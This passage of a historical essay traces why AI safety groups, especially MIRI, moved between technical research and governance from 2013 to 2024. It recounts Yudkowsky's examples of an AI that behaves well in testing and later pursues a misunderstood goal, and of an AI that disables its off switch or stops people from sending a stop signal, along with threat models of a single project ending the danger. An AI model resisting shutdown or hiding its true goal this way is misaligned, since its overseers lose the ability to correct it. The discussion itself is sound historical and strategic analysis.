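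Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, made a more personal criticism in his 2026 retrospective, *What just happened?*. He suggested that people in the field favoured arguments for work that felt important because they felt a need to have an impact, feared wasting their potential, and were drawn to the money, prestige and closeness to power that tend to come with such work. He admitted that this last attraction was a large part of why he had joined OpenAI.

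Ngo's main example is the "overhang" argument. If researchers hold back while computers keep improving, a later breakthrough could use all the spare hardware at once, and AI would advance dangerously fast. Some people concluded that it was safer to make progress now. Ngo observed that each of them tended to defend speeding up whatever they wanted to work on, and assumed that something else would limit progress later. Nearly every ingredient of AI found a defender, so little was left that could limit progress. He blamed the effective altruist habit of justifying work by its expected effects on the world. The future could go in so many ways that a clever person can nearly always find one in which their preferred work is vital.

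Ngo was writing mainly about technical researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. He mentioned governance only briefly, citing safety advocates in Washington who worked on visas for AI researchers and governance people who were thinking of starting a Europe-wide AI project. Applying his argument to the turn toward governance therefore extends it, but the extension is fairly natural because the same movement supplied many of the people. The case for training experts before anyone knows what they will negotiate has the weakness he describes. No outcome would show that the field had trained too many, because a crisis would prove that the training was needed, and without one the experts would still be preparing for it.

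The extension also has limits, because money and prestige were much weaker temptations in early governance work than in the cases Ngo knew best. A researcher who joined OpenAI in 2018 got a high salary and a place at a famous laboratory, while someone who joined the Yale team in early 2017 got little or no pay and a subject that most political scientists had never heard of. People who joined without much pay could still have wanted to feel important.

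### The advice to wait

The strongest reply to these critics is that early governance researchers often told people not to act. Flynn reported a wide consensus in the community against proposing specific policies too soon. He listed questions he couldn't answer, including whether patent and copyright law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether a country should have a national AI laboratory, and whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents. He had heard thoughtful people argue tentatively that openness and antitrust law might be harmful and that invasive surveillance might be good. He thought mistakes would be hard to undo, because a legislature seldom passes a law and then its opposite soon afterwards.

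Brundage likewise put research ahead of advocacy, because there were few good proposals to advocate. He expected that implementing long-term policy would not become especially important for years. He also warned that careless work could do harm. People who feared an AI race might help start one if they told governments that AI would give them an advantage over their rivals and said too little about cooperation.

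Later advice was equally cautious. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* recommends spending the first few years on learning, research and meeting people rather than pushing a particular proposal. One of its reasons is the "unilateralist's curse": if many groups can each act alone, the group that most overestimates a plan will carry it out. If ten groups independently consider a harmful proposal, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one will go ahead is about 65%.

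Organisers who took whatever openings they saw would not have talked like this. The reader with the inside view of Washington did argue for acting while the opportunity lasted, but presented this as a disagreement with the consensus. The reader had quite good reasons, the first being that delay would let people who cared less about safety fill the gap and gain lasting influence. The reader also argued that by introducing officials to AI first, the movement could present it as a safety issue before others presented it as a source of military advantage, and that the field could learn from early mistakes while they were still reversible. Another reader doubted that the basic questions would ever become clear enough, and thought it might be better to start trying things and learn from the results.

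The advice to wait is convincing evidence against the idea that organisers were simply responding to officials. It is weaker evidence against the charge that they wanted influence for its own sake, because a patient person seeking power would also study, make friends and keep quiet about policy until reaching a senior post. Caution about laws also suited the donors, since Karnofsky worried about premature regulation. Flynn's advice to wait applied only to proposing policies, so people could still take jobs in the meantime.

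### Telling opportunism from good judgement

Whether the field later did well is poor evidence either way, because results can depend on luck as well as care. What organisers wrote down before each opening appeared would be more useful evidence. Open Philanthropy does fairly well by this test, because the Georgetown centre was a chance to do something it had publicly chosen years before.

Refusals would be even better evidence, because an opportunist rarely turns anything down. There are some signs of refusal. Most openings in AI policy were in near-term work, and the career guide treated them mainly as training. Flynn thought his colleagues should hold back from giving governments confident advice on liability or autonomous weapons, although they could have offered it. A list of the grants, jobs and invitations that FHI or Open Philanthropy declined in these years, with the reasons, would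 be much stronger evidence.

Another sign is whether people said in advance what would change their minds. Ngo proposed a rule that anyone who makes a complicated strategic decision should state the beliefs it depends on, and admit it if those beliefs turn out to be false. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers document their work openly so that outsiders can challenge it, as a remedy for the heavy reliance on trust and reputation that Ahmed and colleagues found.

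Flynn's essay only partly meets that standard. He explicitly stated his main belief, that concrete policy work should wait until the strategic picture was clear. But he didn't say how anyone would recognise that point or when he expected to reach it. Three years later a reader asked him whether the bottleneck had eased, and the essay now carries a note that he no longer endorses it.

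## Why MIRI and some others kept to technical research

At the beginning of 2013, about two years before the first small governance centres opened, MIRI moved from strategy, outreach and community-building to mathematics. This was the opposite of the turn others made toward governance, and MIRI kept to its choice through Google's purchase of DeepMind, AlphaGo's victories and the arrival of large donors. When Flynn was telling people in 2017 how badly AI strategy needed researchers, MIRI had long since given up most of its own work on the subject.

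MIRI may have valued governance but left it to other groups, in which case it should have welcomed their work and worried if nobody did it. It may instead have had different beliefs about what would make AI safe, in which case its work should have changed when those beliefs did. Or it may have continued technical research out of habit, because it employed mathematicians, and a habit can outlast the reasons people first gave for it.

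### The October 2013 meeting

Karnofsky opened a meeting, whose transcript Open Philanthropy published, by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told one another that MIRI had a bad strategy, but that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why. Yudkowsky answered that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem of Friendly AI and that he didn't expect that to change, "so our mission: just go do it." He said the strategy was to gather people who could map out the theoretical problems and to find the money to pay them.

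Muehlhauser had more reasons than Yudkowsky for keeping to technical research, and was less sure how AI would develop. He thought MIRI had to start making technical progress because no one else would. Technical work also attracted the best thinkers more easily than strategy did, and got more attention from academics. Other groups had also taken over much of MIRI's earlier work.

He was still interested in strategy. He expected that some strategic facts could be learned only by trying to design a Friendly AI, such as how easily a small design mistake could lead to something worse than extinction. He was also starting a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence* so that mathematicians who came to MIRI's workshops would think about strategy too.

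Yudkowsky's reasons depended more on how he expected trouble to arrive. He said he would be much more optimistic about civilisation if he foresaw a series of gradually larger AI disasters that people could plot on a chart, but he expected the worst problems to appear only after a system had begun to improve itself. He imagined an AI that can make people smile only by making them happy. Its programmers test it ten thousand times, and it makes people happy every time. Then it becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly, and it fills the world with smiley faces. The AI has had the same goal all along, but the programmers misunderstood it.

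Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI very strange. Steinhardt said that the world changes all the time, so a system that could not cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. If they were right, developers would see many failures while their systems were still weak, and governments could react to those failures.

Yudkowsky also gave the off switch as an example of an unsolved problem. Suppose a machine's goal is to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks. It will build a shorter stack if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to remove the switch from its own code or put a hand in front of the button. Steinhardt suggested a program that checks for a stop signal every thousand instructions and always obeys it. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would still have a reason to prevent people from sending the signal, and nobody at the meeting had a solution. The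 problem matters for governance too, because a law requiring an off switch is of little use if nobody can build one that the machine won't disable or block.

MIRI did not work only on problems it thought stood directly in the way of safe AI. One of its main topics was the difficulty a program has in trusting a successor that reasons as it does. Yudkowsky said this might turn out not to be an obstacle to AI, but he valued the problem because it was one of the few in the field precise enough for other people to work on. Steinhardt had heard him say so several times and had still assumed that MIRI thought the problem was important.

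Karnofsky thought the whole task was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained. He thought it needed a field like string theory, with a large, decentralised community of brilliant academics. Yudkowsky replied that people who proposed designs for Friendly AI hardly ever asked how their designs could fail, as a computer security expert would. Karnofsky said this was normal for people who had given a subject only casual attention, and that they would get much better once the field had some credibility. Amodei thought Yudkowsky's position was circular, because all of Yudkowsky's evidence that other researchers lacked the right skills came from Friendly AI, the subject whose importance was in dispute.

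This disagreement was about academics, but it also bears on governance. Yudkowsky saw people failing to deal with the problem and expected them to keep failing, while his critics expected institutions to improve as the problem was taken more seriously. The Puerto Rico conference, fifteen months later, gave Karnofsky's side some support.

### Governments and companies at the meeting

Yudkowsky said he would find an open academic field more attractive if he could picture how everyone might learn to build a Friendly AI without anyone learning to build an unsafe one five years earlier. He thought that only about a tenth of the work concerned the AI's goals and that the rest was building the AI itself to an unusually strict standard, so published results could help a careless competitor.

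Karnofsky answered that people in the past had sometimes recognised that a technology was dangerous and agreed not to do certain things with it until everyone was ready. He added that in many of these cases a government had taken control of the technology. Yudkowsky recalled how the physicist Leo Szilard had enlisted Einstein to warn President Roosevelt about nuclear chain reactions, and said he would not expect a president to take such a letter seriously now. Amodei pointed to the geneticist George Church, whose ideas President Obama had backed with $100 million, but admitted that Church had done more than write a letter.

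Yudkowsky thought that well-known AI researchers might get a similar sum by promising to fight terrorism, but he was much less sure that anyone could explain Friendly AI to politicians. He ranked dangers from easiest to hardest to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought governments could understand the list only as far as viruses. Amodei thought officials understood biology better than that. He believed that DARPA, the American military's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of the dangers. Karnofsky "strongly" disagreed with Yudkowsky and said it was not that hard to get powerful people to support caution about a technology with military implications.

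Their examples were mostly about whether officials listen, which is only part of the question. Roosevelt listened to Szilard and Einstein, and the eventual result was the atomic bomb. That precedent offered little encouragement to people who wanted governments to be careful with AI.

MIRI's leaders were thinking about large companies before Google bought DeepMind, and saw them as a reason to do technical work early. In the discussion, Amodei guessed that Google might build a visual system as good as a human's within 10 or 20 years. Muehlhauser thought the fastest route to general AI was probably a clumsy combination of machine learning and other existing methods. Yudkowsky said he would be fairly comfortable putting Google's visual system inside a Friendly AI, as long as it only learned about the world and did not choose actions. But he doubted that anyone could add safety to a complete AI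 after a company had assembled it from such parts.

### MIRI's strategy in 2017

MIRI published a fuller account of its reasoning at the end of 2017, as the "strategic background" to its yearly fundraiser. It worked backward from a good outcome, asking how each step would most likely come about, until it reached something people could do now.

1. The aim is a good long-run future for all sentient beings. Nobody can yet say with confidence what that would look like, and anyone who rushes to fix one version in place will probably make catastrophic mistakes.
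2. People therefore need a stable period in which they can improve their knowledge and judgement before they decide.
3. Somebody first has to end the "acute risk period", the years in which general AI might cause an existential catastrophe.
4. To do this, they need some technology that greatly reduces the risk.
5. The likeliest way to get that technology in time is to use general AI for a fairly small set of scientific and engineering tasks.
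6. This AI should have only the abilities it needs for those tasks, because every further ability makes it harder to align.
7. Its developers need a lead over their rivals, a secure and well-run project, and a thorough understanding of what each part of the system is doing.
8. They can understand it that well only if leading researchers deliberately choose designs that are easy to understand and align. MIRI expected that most other designs would take years of extra work to make safe.

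MIRI worked on the eighth step. Traditional theories of decision-making, for example, assume a sharp boundary between the agent and its surroundings, like the one between a player and a video game. But a real AI is part of the world it reasons about, and it can change itself or build other agents. MIRI's researchers looked for places where the theories fail because of this, and planned to share what they learned with the leading developers.

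The builder in the fifth step could be anything from a small Silicon Valley startup to a large multinational collaboration, depending on how expensive general AI turned out to be and how many new ideas it needed. MIRI's strategy therefore no longer depended on the small-team scenario, though it still required one project to get far enough ahead to end the danger before anyone else caused a disaster. This helps explain why evidence about the cost of AI had so little effect on MIRI. Someone who expects a billion-dollar laboratory to build the first general AI, and expects that AI to decide everything, still needs to know how to make it safe.

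Much of the seventh step is about governance, since it involves questions about institutions, such as how a project gets a lead, who controls it and whether its rivals will slow down. Dafoe's agenda for the new field covered similar questions. MIRI listed these conditions but researched other problems. The fourth step assumes that a technology will end the danger, but an international agreement might end it instead, or at least delay it.

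Choosing the most likely answer at each step can also produce a plan that is unlikely as a whole. If each of the seven links between the steps held in 70% of the futures that turn out well, and the links were independent, the full chain would hold in only about 8% of them. MIRI partly allowed for this by adding that other routes to a good outcome, which it did not specify, were less likely but still deserved some of the world's resources.

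### The conditions for an adequate project

In November 2017 an AI researcher asked what a good project to build general AI would look like. Yudkowsky replied in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote that month but published only in 2022. He said nobody could join such a project because none existed or was close to existing. He gave six conditions and described several levels of performance on each. The table shows the level he called adequate.

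| Condition | What an adequate project has |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | A board that fully understands the danger and accepts that technical leaders may prepare to erase the AI |
| Research closure | Agreement by everyone on the project to keep its work secret and share it only with those who need it |
| Operational security | Enough protection that a major government could not quietly steal the code without unusual effort |
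| Commitment to the common good | Leaders who put avoiding harm to humanity first, and whose long-run goal is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought longer |
| Alignment mindset | A technical leader who can invent deep safety measures and has almost unlimited authority to impose them |
| Resources | A two-year lead over everyone else |

The demand for secrecy rested on Yudkowsky's expectation that a project would have to spend at least a year with an AI it could not yet use safely, even for the one task that would stop others from destroying the world. During that year, anyone who removed the safeguards and ran the AI at full power could destroy the world at once. A spy agency that stole the code might do this for fear that another agency would do it first. Even leaked ideas could be fatal, since a competitor might then build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labour.

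In this view, governments are mainly a danger, because they might steal the AI or misuse their control over it. Yudkowsky thought the best security would be the kind that protects military secrets, but he saw no way to get it without giving power over the AI to people he did not trust. His ideal was a single global project, with far more computers and researchers than anybody else, that would take ten extra years to make its AI safe. But he advised against trying to create one, because he thought the attempt would only produce a more dangerous competitor. He also thought that if the project did succeed in controlling its AI, the politicians in charge might do something terrible with it.

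DeepMind came closest to having the necessary resources. Yudkowsky guessed that it might be able to save the world if it also became far more secretive and secure and let a trustworthy group inside the company take control. He thought OpenAI did better safety research but was behind in several other respects. The hardest condition to meet was alignment mindset, because people who lack it cannot tell who has it. In practice, he wrote, a new project would probably have to trust him or Nate Soares. He didn't rule out a project with Christiano in charge of the technical side.

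Amodei's 2013 complaint also applies here. Almost nobody outside MIRI could meet the hardest condition, and MIRI's founder judged who met it. The other conditions are easier to defend on their own, since any laboratory with a dangerous product needs a sensible board and good security. But if all six are necessary, and governments are likely to make several of them harder to meet, policy researchers have little left to do.

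### The dispute over MIRI's plan to build AI

People who knew MIRI well disagree about whether it meant to run such a project itself. If it did, it had another reason to avoid governance work, because a group that hopes to build a world-changing machine in secret would not want to attract regulators' attention.

The evidence from 2013 is mixed on whether MIRI planned to build a Friendly AI itself. "Just go do it" sounds like a plan to build something, but Yudkowsky added at the same meeting that the work didn't necessarily have to happen at MIRI, so long as the people on some project were far more worried about safety than those on any existing one. He said he was prepared to learn one day that the National Security Agency had been running a better Friendly AI project for ten years. Muehlhauser raised the objection that a non-profit team could hardly finish before the rest of the world, and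 called it quite reasonable. Yudkowsky said he didn't think in those terms, but looked at the problem and tried to direct resources toward it.

One of the most persistent critics was Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money. Dai argued in 2013 that any design for a Friendly AI would have to include answers to many philosophical questions, and that some of these answers might govern the world forever. He thought that because philosophers had settled almost no important question despite centuries of progress, a small team could not be sure enough of its answers to switch the machine on. He feared that Yudkowsky would get the philosophy wrong and believe he had got it right, not that he would fail and waste his donors' money.

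Yudkowsky thought the true answers to such questions would fit on a page once people cleared up their confusions. Dai replied that a short answer can still be hard to find, and gave the example of a famous open problem in computer science whose answer is a single yes or no. Others in the discussion said that MIRI's actual strategy for 2013 was to make mathematical progress and interest academics. Dai saw this as preparation for the small team, because MIRI would then have people to hire later. He said he would be happy to see MIRI train safety experts for other projects, or push for regulation of AI. The person who had mentioned those options thought MIRI was probably better suited to technical research.

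After its 2017 fundraiser, MIRI responded to at least two readers who had mistaken the eight steps for its own plan. In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that the steps described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. MIRI was trying to understand the eighth step and help developers choose better designs, "not trying to develop AGI." When a reader later asked for the promised further details, Bensinger answered that some topics were sensitive and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to put its thoughts into words it was comfortable publishing.

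Wei Dai reopened the argument in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), calling MIRI's plan of about 2013 a bad one even if alignment had turned out to be easy. He argued that a small team in a hurry could not have found every hidden flaw, so it would either have been too cautious to ever switch the AI on or have gambled with everyone's lives by doing so. The plan would also have given a few people enormous power, which he argued most of the world would not have agreed to. He thought it had also encouraged DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race and made it harder for advocates of a pause to get attention.

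Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that most of these faults would apply to anyone who built such a machine. He argued that if somebody was going to build it anyway, the plan had to be compared with the alternatives, and a large public project would probably have ignored the same hidden flaws. He also doubted that DeepMind's founders had been trying to beat MIRI. He thought they were more likely to have been influenced by Yudkowsky's talks and introductions than by his plan to build such a machine.

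Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to Dai's description of the plan. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about ten years, and he remembered their strategy as making technical progress, building a public field and helping important decision-makers think more clearly. Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, recalled conversations there about what a limited AI could do to end the danger, such as destroying the world's advanced computer chips. She wasn't sure how much of this MIRI expected to do itself. After the discussion Dai removed the words "take over the world" from his post, and he now describes the plan as building a "world-altering" Friendly AI. He also added a quotation from Muehlhauser, who wrote in 2013 that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI.

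In 2026 Dai made a similar complaint about Ngo's retrospective. He said that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have funded a tiny team's attempt to build a self-improving AI. When Ngo asked for a source, Dai cited the 2013 plan, the lack of any clear retraction, and a conversation in which Taylor had told him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push toward general AI. Ngo thought the plan would have failed harmlessly anyway, because MIRI meant to solve the theory first and would have built nothing without it.

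It appears that in 2013 Yudkowsky wanted MIRI or a very similar organisation to build the first general AI, and that by the end of 2017 MIRI officially saw itself as an adviser to other developers. The years in between are less clear, because Dai's evidence for them is partly second-hand and Bensinger was speaking for an organisation that admitted it was not telling outsiders everything.

The dispute matters less for the turn toward governance than it seems to, because MIRI would have needed the same mathematics whether it meant to build AI itself or to advise others who were building it. But an adviser has little reason to fear regulators. So if MIRI had really given up the idea of building AI by 2017, secrecy about its own project cannot explain why it still did no policy work.

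### Groups that stayed technical for other reasons

Groups other than MIRI also left governance alone. The Center for Human-Compatible AI did mostly technical work, as did Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and their colleagues. Their beliefs were quite different from Yudkowsky's.

At the 2013 meeting Steinhardt described research, later central to the Berkeley centre, in which a program infers what people want from their behaviour. For example, a program might be given a list of features that could matter to a driver, such as bumps, grip and whether the car is on the road, and then search for the goals that best explain how a person drives. Steinhardt thought companies had good commercial reasons to improve such methods, since people would want machines to do things that are hard to specify by hand. Yudkowsky replied that the programmers had already supplied the concept of a slippery road, and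 that he would have been impressed if the program had formed it by itself. He expected commercial systems to stay well below human understanding and then improve too suddenly for this gradual progress to help.

Christiano was even more hopeful. In the 2013 exchange with Dai, he argued that people could build machines that followed their wishes, or left them in control, without first settling the major questions of philosophy. He would tentatively welcome anything that brought forward serious safety work by twice as much as it brought forward advanced AI. Dai answered that people who cared only about the near future, or had very simple goals, could use each new kind of AI without waiting for the safety work, and would gradually take over the economy from more careful people. He thought only a single authority with worldwide power could prevent this.

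That was an argument for an extreme form of governance, made by a critic of technical research four years before Dafoe drafted his agenda. Christiano accepted that competition was a danger but did not think it required a world authority, and he kept working on alignment.

Beliefs about the speed of AI progress don't seem to have determined who worked on technical research and who worked on governance. Christiano expected gradual progress, which makes laws more useful, but he stayed in technical research. Bostrom, like Yudkowsky, took the possibility of a sudden jump very seriously, yet his institute opened a governance programme. Expecting gradual progress may have made governance more attractive, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for someone to take up governance work.

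The researchers' skills explain more of their focus on technical work. Russell, a computer scientist, worked in a department where he could supervise students and publish on the technical side of the problem. Christiano and Steinhardt were also much better suited to mathematics or machine learning than to diplomacy. They could leave policy to others without thinking it was hopeless, as Amodei and his co-authors did in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

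FHI did both technical and governance work, which its broad remit made easy. It already had philosophers and mathematicians, and its researcher Stuart Armstrong worked on both the control of AI and the mathematics of arms races. Dafoe brought a research programme and a team with him, so FHI didn't have to retrain its mathematicians as political scientists. To do the same, MIRI, with its small technical staff, would have had to hire outside its expertise or take people away from the work it thought most urgent.

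### Division of labour, belief and habit

A division of labour explains why MIRI did not return to governance after 2017 better than it explains MIRI's choice in 2013. Muehlhauser's 2013 account is good evidence for such a division, because it names the groups that had taken over MIRI's other activities. MIRI also handled a grant for AI Impacts, which studied strategy, and said in 2017 that less likely routes to safety deserved support from somebody. But the work it handed over in 2013 was strategy research, community-building and training in rationality. No group was then doing much to influence governments about AI risk, so MIRI could not have been leaving that work to a group already doing it.

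Yudkowsky's beliefs explain more of his choice. He expected little warning, thought most designs would be very hard to make safe afterwards, and doubted that politicians could understand the problem. If he was right, an early theory of safe design was worth more than almost anything a government could do. His later behaviour fits this explanation. When MIRI's leaders lost confidence in their research, they did not continue it for its own sake, and the organisation eventually made policy its main work. In a discussion of *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, one employee described the early mathematical research as a clear success, but said an ambitious push in 2020 and 2021 led to essentially nothing.

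There are also some signs of habit. Between 2013 and 2017 MIRI's idea of the goal changed a great deal, from a Friendly AI that would shape the whole future to a limited one that would do a few tasks and buy time. One participant in the 2025 discussion dated the change to about 2016, though without much confidence. MIRI never fully explained the change, and it kept working on decision theory and on programs that reason about themselves throughout. It may have continued this work out of habit. MIRI would say the work mattered for either goal, and a theory of how agents reason could well be useful for both. By the end of 2017 MIRI was hiring software engineers to test new approaches, so any habit was of doing technical research in general rather than repeating the same mathematics.

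The careers of MIRI's two leaders are better evidence of whether belief or habit kept it on technical research than anything MIRI published. Both had helped choose the small organisation's technical strategy. Muehlhauser, who had seen that strategy partly as MIRI's share of a larger job, left in 2015 and within four years was assessing Open Philanthropy's largest governance grant. Yudkowsky, who thought almost everything depended on the technical problem, stayed at MIRI.

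## Doubts that governments could be moved, and MIRI's reversal

MIRI's leaders kept to technical research partly because they had little hope for the main alternative, government action. In the 2010s they doubted that officials would take AI risk seriously in time, and expected those who did to act badly or start a race. They also doubted that states could reach and enforce an agreement strong enough to remove the danger, and thought somebody would have to find a technical solution anyway. Nobody at MIRI seems to have laid out these doubts as a single argument in quite this form. In 2023 MIRI decided to prioritize influencing governments, which makes it possible to check how much the doubts had mattered.

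### Officials' attention to the risk

In 2013 MIRI asked Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell researcher, how well policy-makers had handled past events that resembled the arrival of general AI. He and Muehlhauser wanted threats that came at an unpredictable time, were largely unfamiliar to the world, endangered the policy-makers themselves, and required global coordination and careful work in advance for a good outcome. According to MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), climate change was a poor match because most of the harm falls on people in poor countries, and smallpox was a poor match because it had been killing people for thousands of years before anyone tried to eradicate it.

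The 2008 financial crisis was a better match. It hurt most businesses and workers, including many people in power, who still failed to prevent it. Officials had ignored a warning about excessive borrowing, and some of the dangers fell outside every agency's responsibility. Sinick called this a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would deal successfully with AI. MIRI drew no confident conclusion. Sinick's evidence was thin because he relied on a single book about the crisis. He had also barely studied the most encouraging case, in which governments may have responded surprisingly quickly to the discovery that chemicals called CFCs were destroying the ozone layer.

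Muehlhauser was more pessimistic a year later, in MIRI's *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* (2014). He described a meeting of influential people from science, finance and politics at which someone suggested that countries copy one another's best practices, such as making organ donation the default. Everyone agreed that this was obviously a good idea and that it would never happen. Muehlhauser thought that handling self-improving AI well looked much harder than many things governments routinely fail to do. He admitted that his view rested on many impressions of how the world works rather than on any single argument or trend. He added that if governments were going to deal with AI as they had dealt with CFCs, there might be more urgent work than Friendly AI theory. So for at least one of MIRI's leaders at the time, the case for technical research depended partly on doubts about governments.

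People close to MIRI disagreed about how well the world's elites would manage the creation of AI. Muehlhauser collected some of their opinions in *Elites and AI* (2013). Christiano thought that serious observers would see human-level AI coming, perhaps years ahead, and that governments would become more concerned as it approached. He also expected each difficult control problem to follow a slightly easier one. Sinick was optimistic too, because even people who don't care about the distant future have a reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill them. Wei Dai expected a "last-minute scramble by mainstream elites" to slow AI down, which would probably come too late.

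Governance researchers such as Brundage and Dafoe mostly accepted that officials are slow but thought this was a reason to start early, for instance by training experts. This is a good reply if officials eventually ask for advice while there is still time to use it. If Dai was right about the scramble, it would be too late for even trained experts to help.

### The danger of a race

Attention from governments could also make things worse. The economist James Miller, whom Muehlhauser quoted among the pessimists, imagined that the American and Chinese militaries both want superhuman AI. Each can work slowly and fairly safely, or quickly and dangerously. Both would prefer that neither hurries. But each may hurry whatever it expects the other to do, either to win against a slow rival or to avoid losing to a fast one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what seems best for itself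 and both end up worse off.

Whether the two countries are in this position depends on how much they dislike losing. Suppose each values winning at 1 and a disaster at 0. Countries that go at the same speed are equally likely to win, and a country that hurries alone wins 90% of the time. A hurried AI causes a disaster 30% of the time, and a slow one never does. The table shows the average value of the outcome for one country.

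| | Rival's safe success worth 0 | Rival's safe success worth 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Only this country hurries | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Only the rival hurries | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Both hurry | 0.35 | 0.56 |

If a rival's success is worth nothing, hurrying is better whatever the rival does, and both countries end up with 0.35 instead of 0.50. If a rival's success is worth 0.6, neither country gains by hurrying while the other goes slowly. Each would still hurry if it expected the other to, so an agreement could hold only if each could check that the other was complying. Nobody knows the real values, but the example shows why governance researchers cared about trust and verification. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar result about enmity in their 2013 model.

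Muehlhauser gave a gentler example in 2014, from the economist Thomas Schelling. Hockey players left to themselves almost never wear helmets, because going without one gives a slight advantage, yet nearly all would vote in a secret ballot to make helmets compulsory. Muehlhauser used this to explain why AI would be hard to control, but it is also a standard argument for regulation. States, however, have no authority above them that can impose rules the way a league can on its players.

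Dafoe and Brundage feared a race as much as MIRI did, while Karnofsky worried more that governments would regulate too soon. Dafoe and Brundage saw the danger as a reason to advise governments carefully. Avoiding governments would not have kept them out of AI, since China and the United States were making plans for it by 2017 without help from people worried about catastrophe.

### Reaching and enforcing an agreement

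Yudkowsky and colleagues had written in 2010 that a restrictive treaty would be difficult to enforce. In 2014 Muehlhauser quoted the political scientist David Victor, who had said the actions needed to limit global warming were "so heroic that we're not going to see them on this planet." Muehlhauser thought the same of the actions that self-improving AI would require, at least for some time. Even if the first teams were careful, he expected that smaller and less careful teams would find it easier every year to build the same thing. An agreement would therefore have to become stricter as technology improved.

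The fullest statement of this doubt came after the 2010s, in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (Soares, 2022), which discussed the idea that a frightening accident would make governments act. In early 2021, Soares had advised effective altruists to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI, and suggested a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Such a ban should be far easier than one on AI, because much of the research depends on public money, no large industry profits from it, and millions of people had just died in a pandemic. But the campaign had achieved "approximately nothing", and he concluded that governments would not coordinate on AI either.

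Some readers thought this was too much to conclude from one case. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that a government can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. Another reader pointed out that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons had probably been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, because states wanted the weapons much more. Replying to a second copy of Soares's post, someone who had worked on British policy during the pandemic recalled that influencing it was easy and that few people were trying. A reader who worked on reforming institutions said that campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a major law and expect many failures along the way.

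In another reply, the writer Kaj Sotala supported Soares. He recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg had studied past bans and found that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them." Chemical weapons are not very effective in modern warfare, and manufacturers had good substitutes for CFCs, but companies and armies badly want AI. Another reader quoted Yudkowsky, who contrasted AI with nuclear weapons. Few countries can mine uranium, and bombs don't make their owners richer, whereas more powerful AI produces more wealth until it becomes catastrophic, and nobody knows where that point is. Better software also keeps reducing the hardware an AI needs. He conceded that control might be more feasible if only a few suppliers could make the chips.

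We have to rely on later recollection to judge how much this doubt shaped MIRI's own strategy. In January 2024, MIRI wrote that the difficulties of an international agreement were so obvious that, until recently, it had placed much more hope in using aligned AI to stop others from building the dangerous kind. This is believable, because Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that a single defector could defeat a political strategy, and MIRI's 2017 strategy relied on technology to end the danger. But when Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser told Open Philanthropy in 2013 why MIRI had moved to mathematics, they gave other reasons.

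### The need for a technical solution

The last part of the argument was that even a successful treaty would only buy time, because banning dangerous AI wouldn't show anyone how to build safe AI. Muehlhauser wrote in 2014 that self-improving AI would require solutions to philosophical problems that don't arise in, for example, safe autopilot software. He added that people usually get things right after dozens or hundreds of failures, and that with AI they might have only a few chances.

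This is true unless people are willing to give up advanced AI for good. But it doesn't follow that technical research should come first. If researchers need thirty years to make advanced AI safe and companies will build it in ten, closing the twenty-year gap is a problem for governments. Somebody also has to make sure that developers use a safe design once one exists. Dafoe's research agenda treated technical and political work as parts of the same task, and his institute did both.

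By 2024, according to MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares had come to believe that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They thought humanity should first find ways to make people smarter, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to those people. This would take a long time, which a treaty could provide. Soares said he did not think alignment was extraordinarily hard on a purely technical level. He was pessimistic because hardly anyone seemed to be working on the hard parts, and he didn't expect most people to see the need for that work until it was too late.

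### The change of strategy in 2023

MIRI lost confidence in its technical work well before it became more hopeful about governments. In 2017 it had begun a new alignment research programme that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", and MIRI began to scale back its research around then. It spent the next two years looking for better plans, writing down its views and debating with other researchers. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim". MIRI still did not turn to policy. Soares published his post about the failure of pandemic policy in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

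In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would now probably take priority over research. The main aim was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. If governments would not agree to that yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

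MIRI gave three main reasons for its reversal. It had come to think that alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been more impressive than some MIRI staff expected, which suggested that general AI might need few or no further advances in algorithms. In a poll that autumn, the median MIRI researcher expected general AI in nine years. Finally, the public and policy-makers had been more receptive to the argument about extinction than MIRI had predicted.

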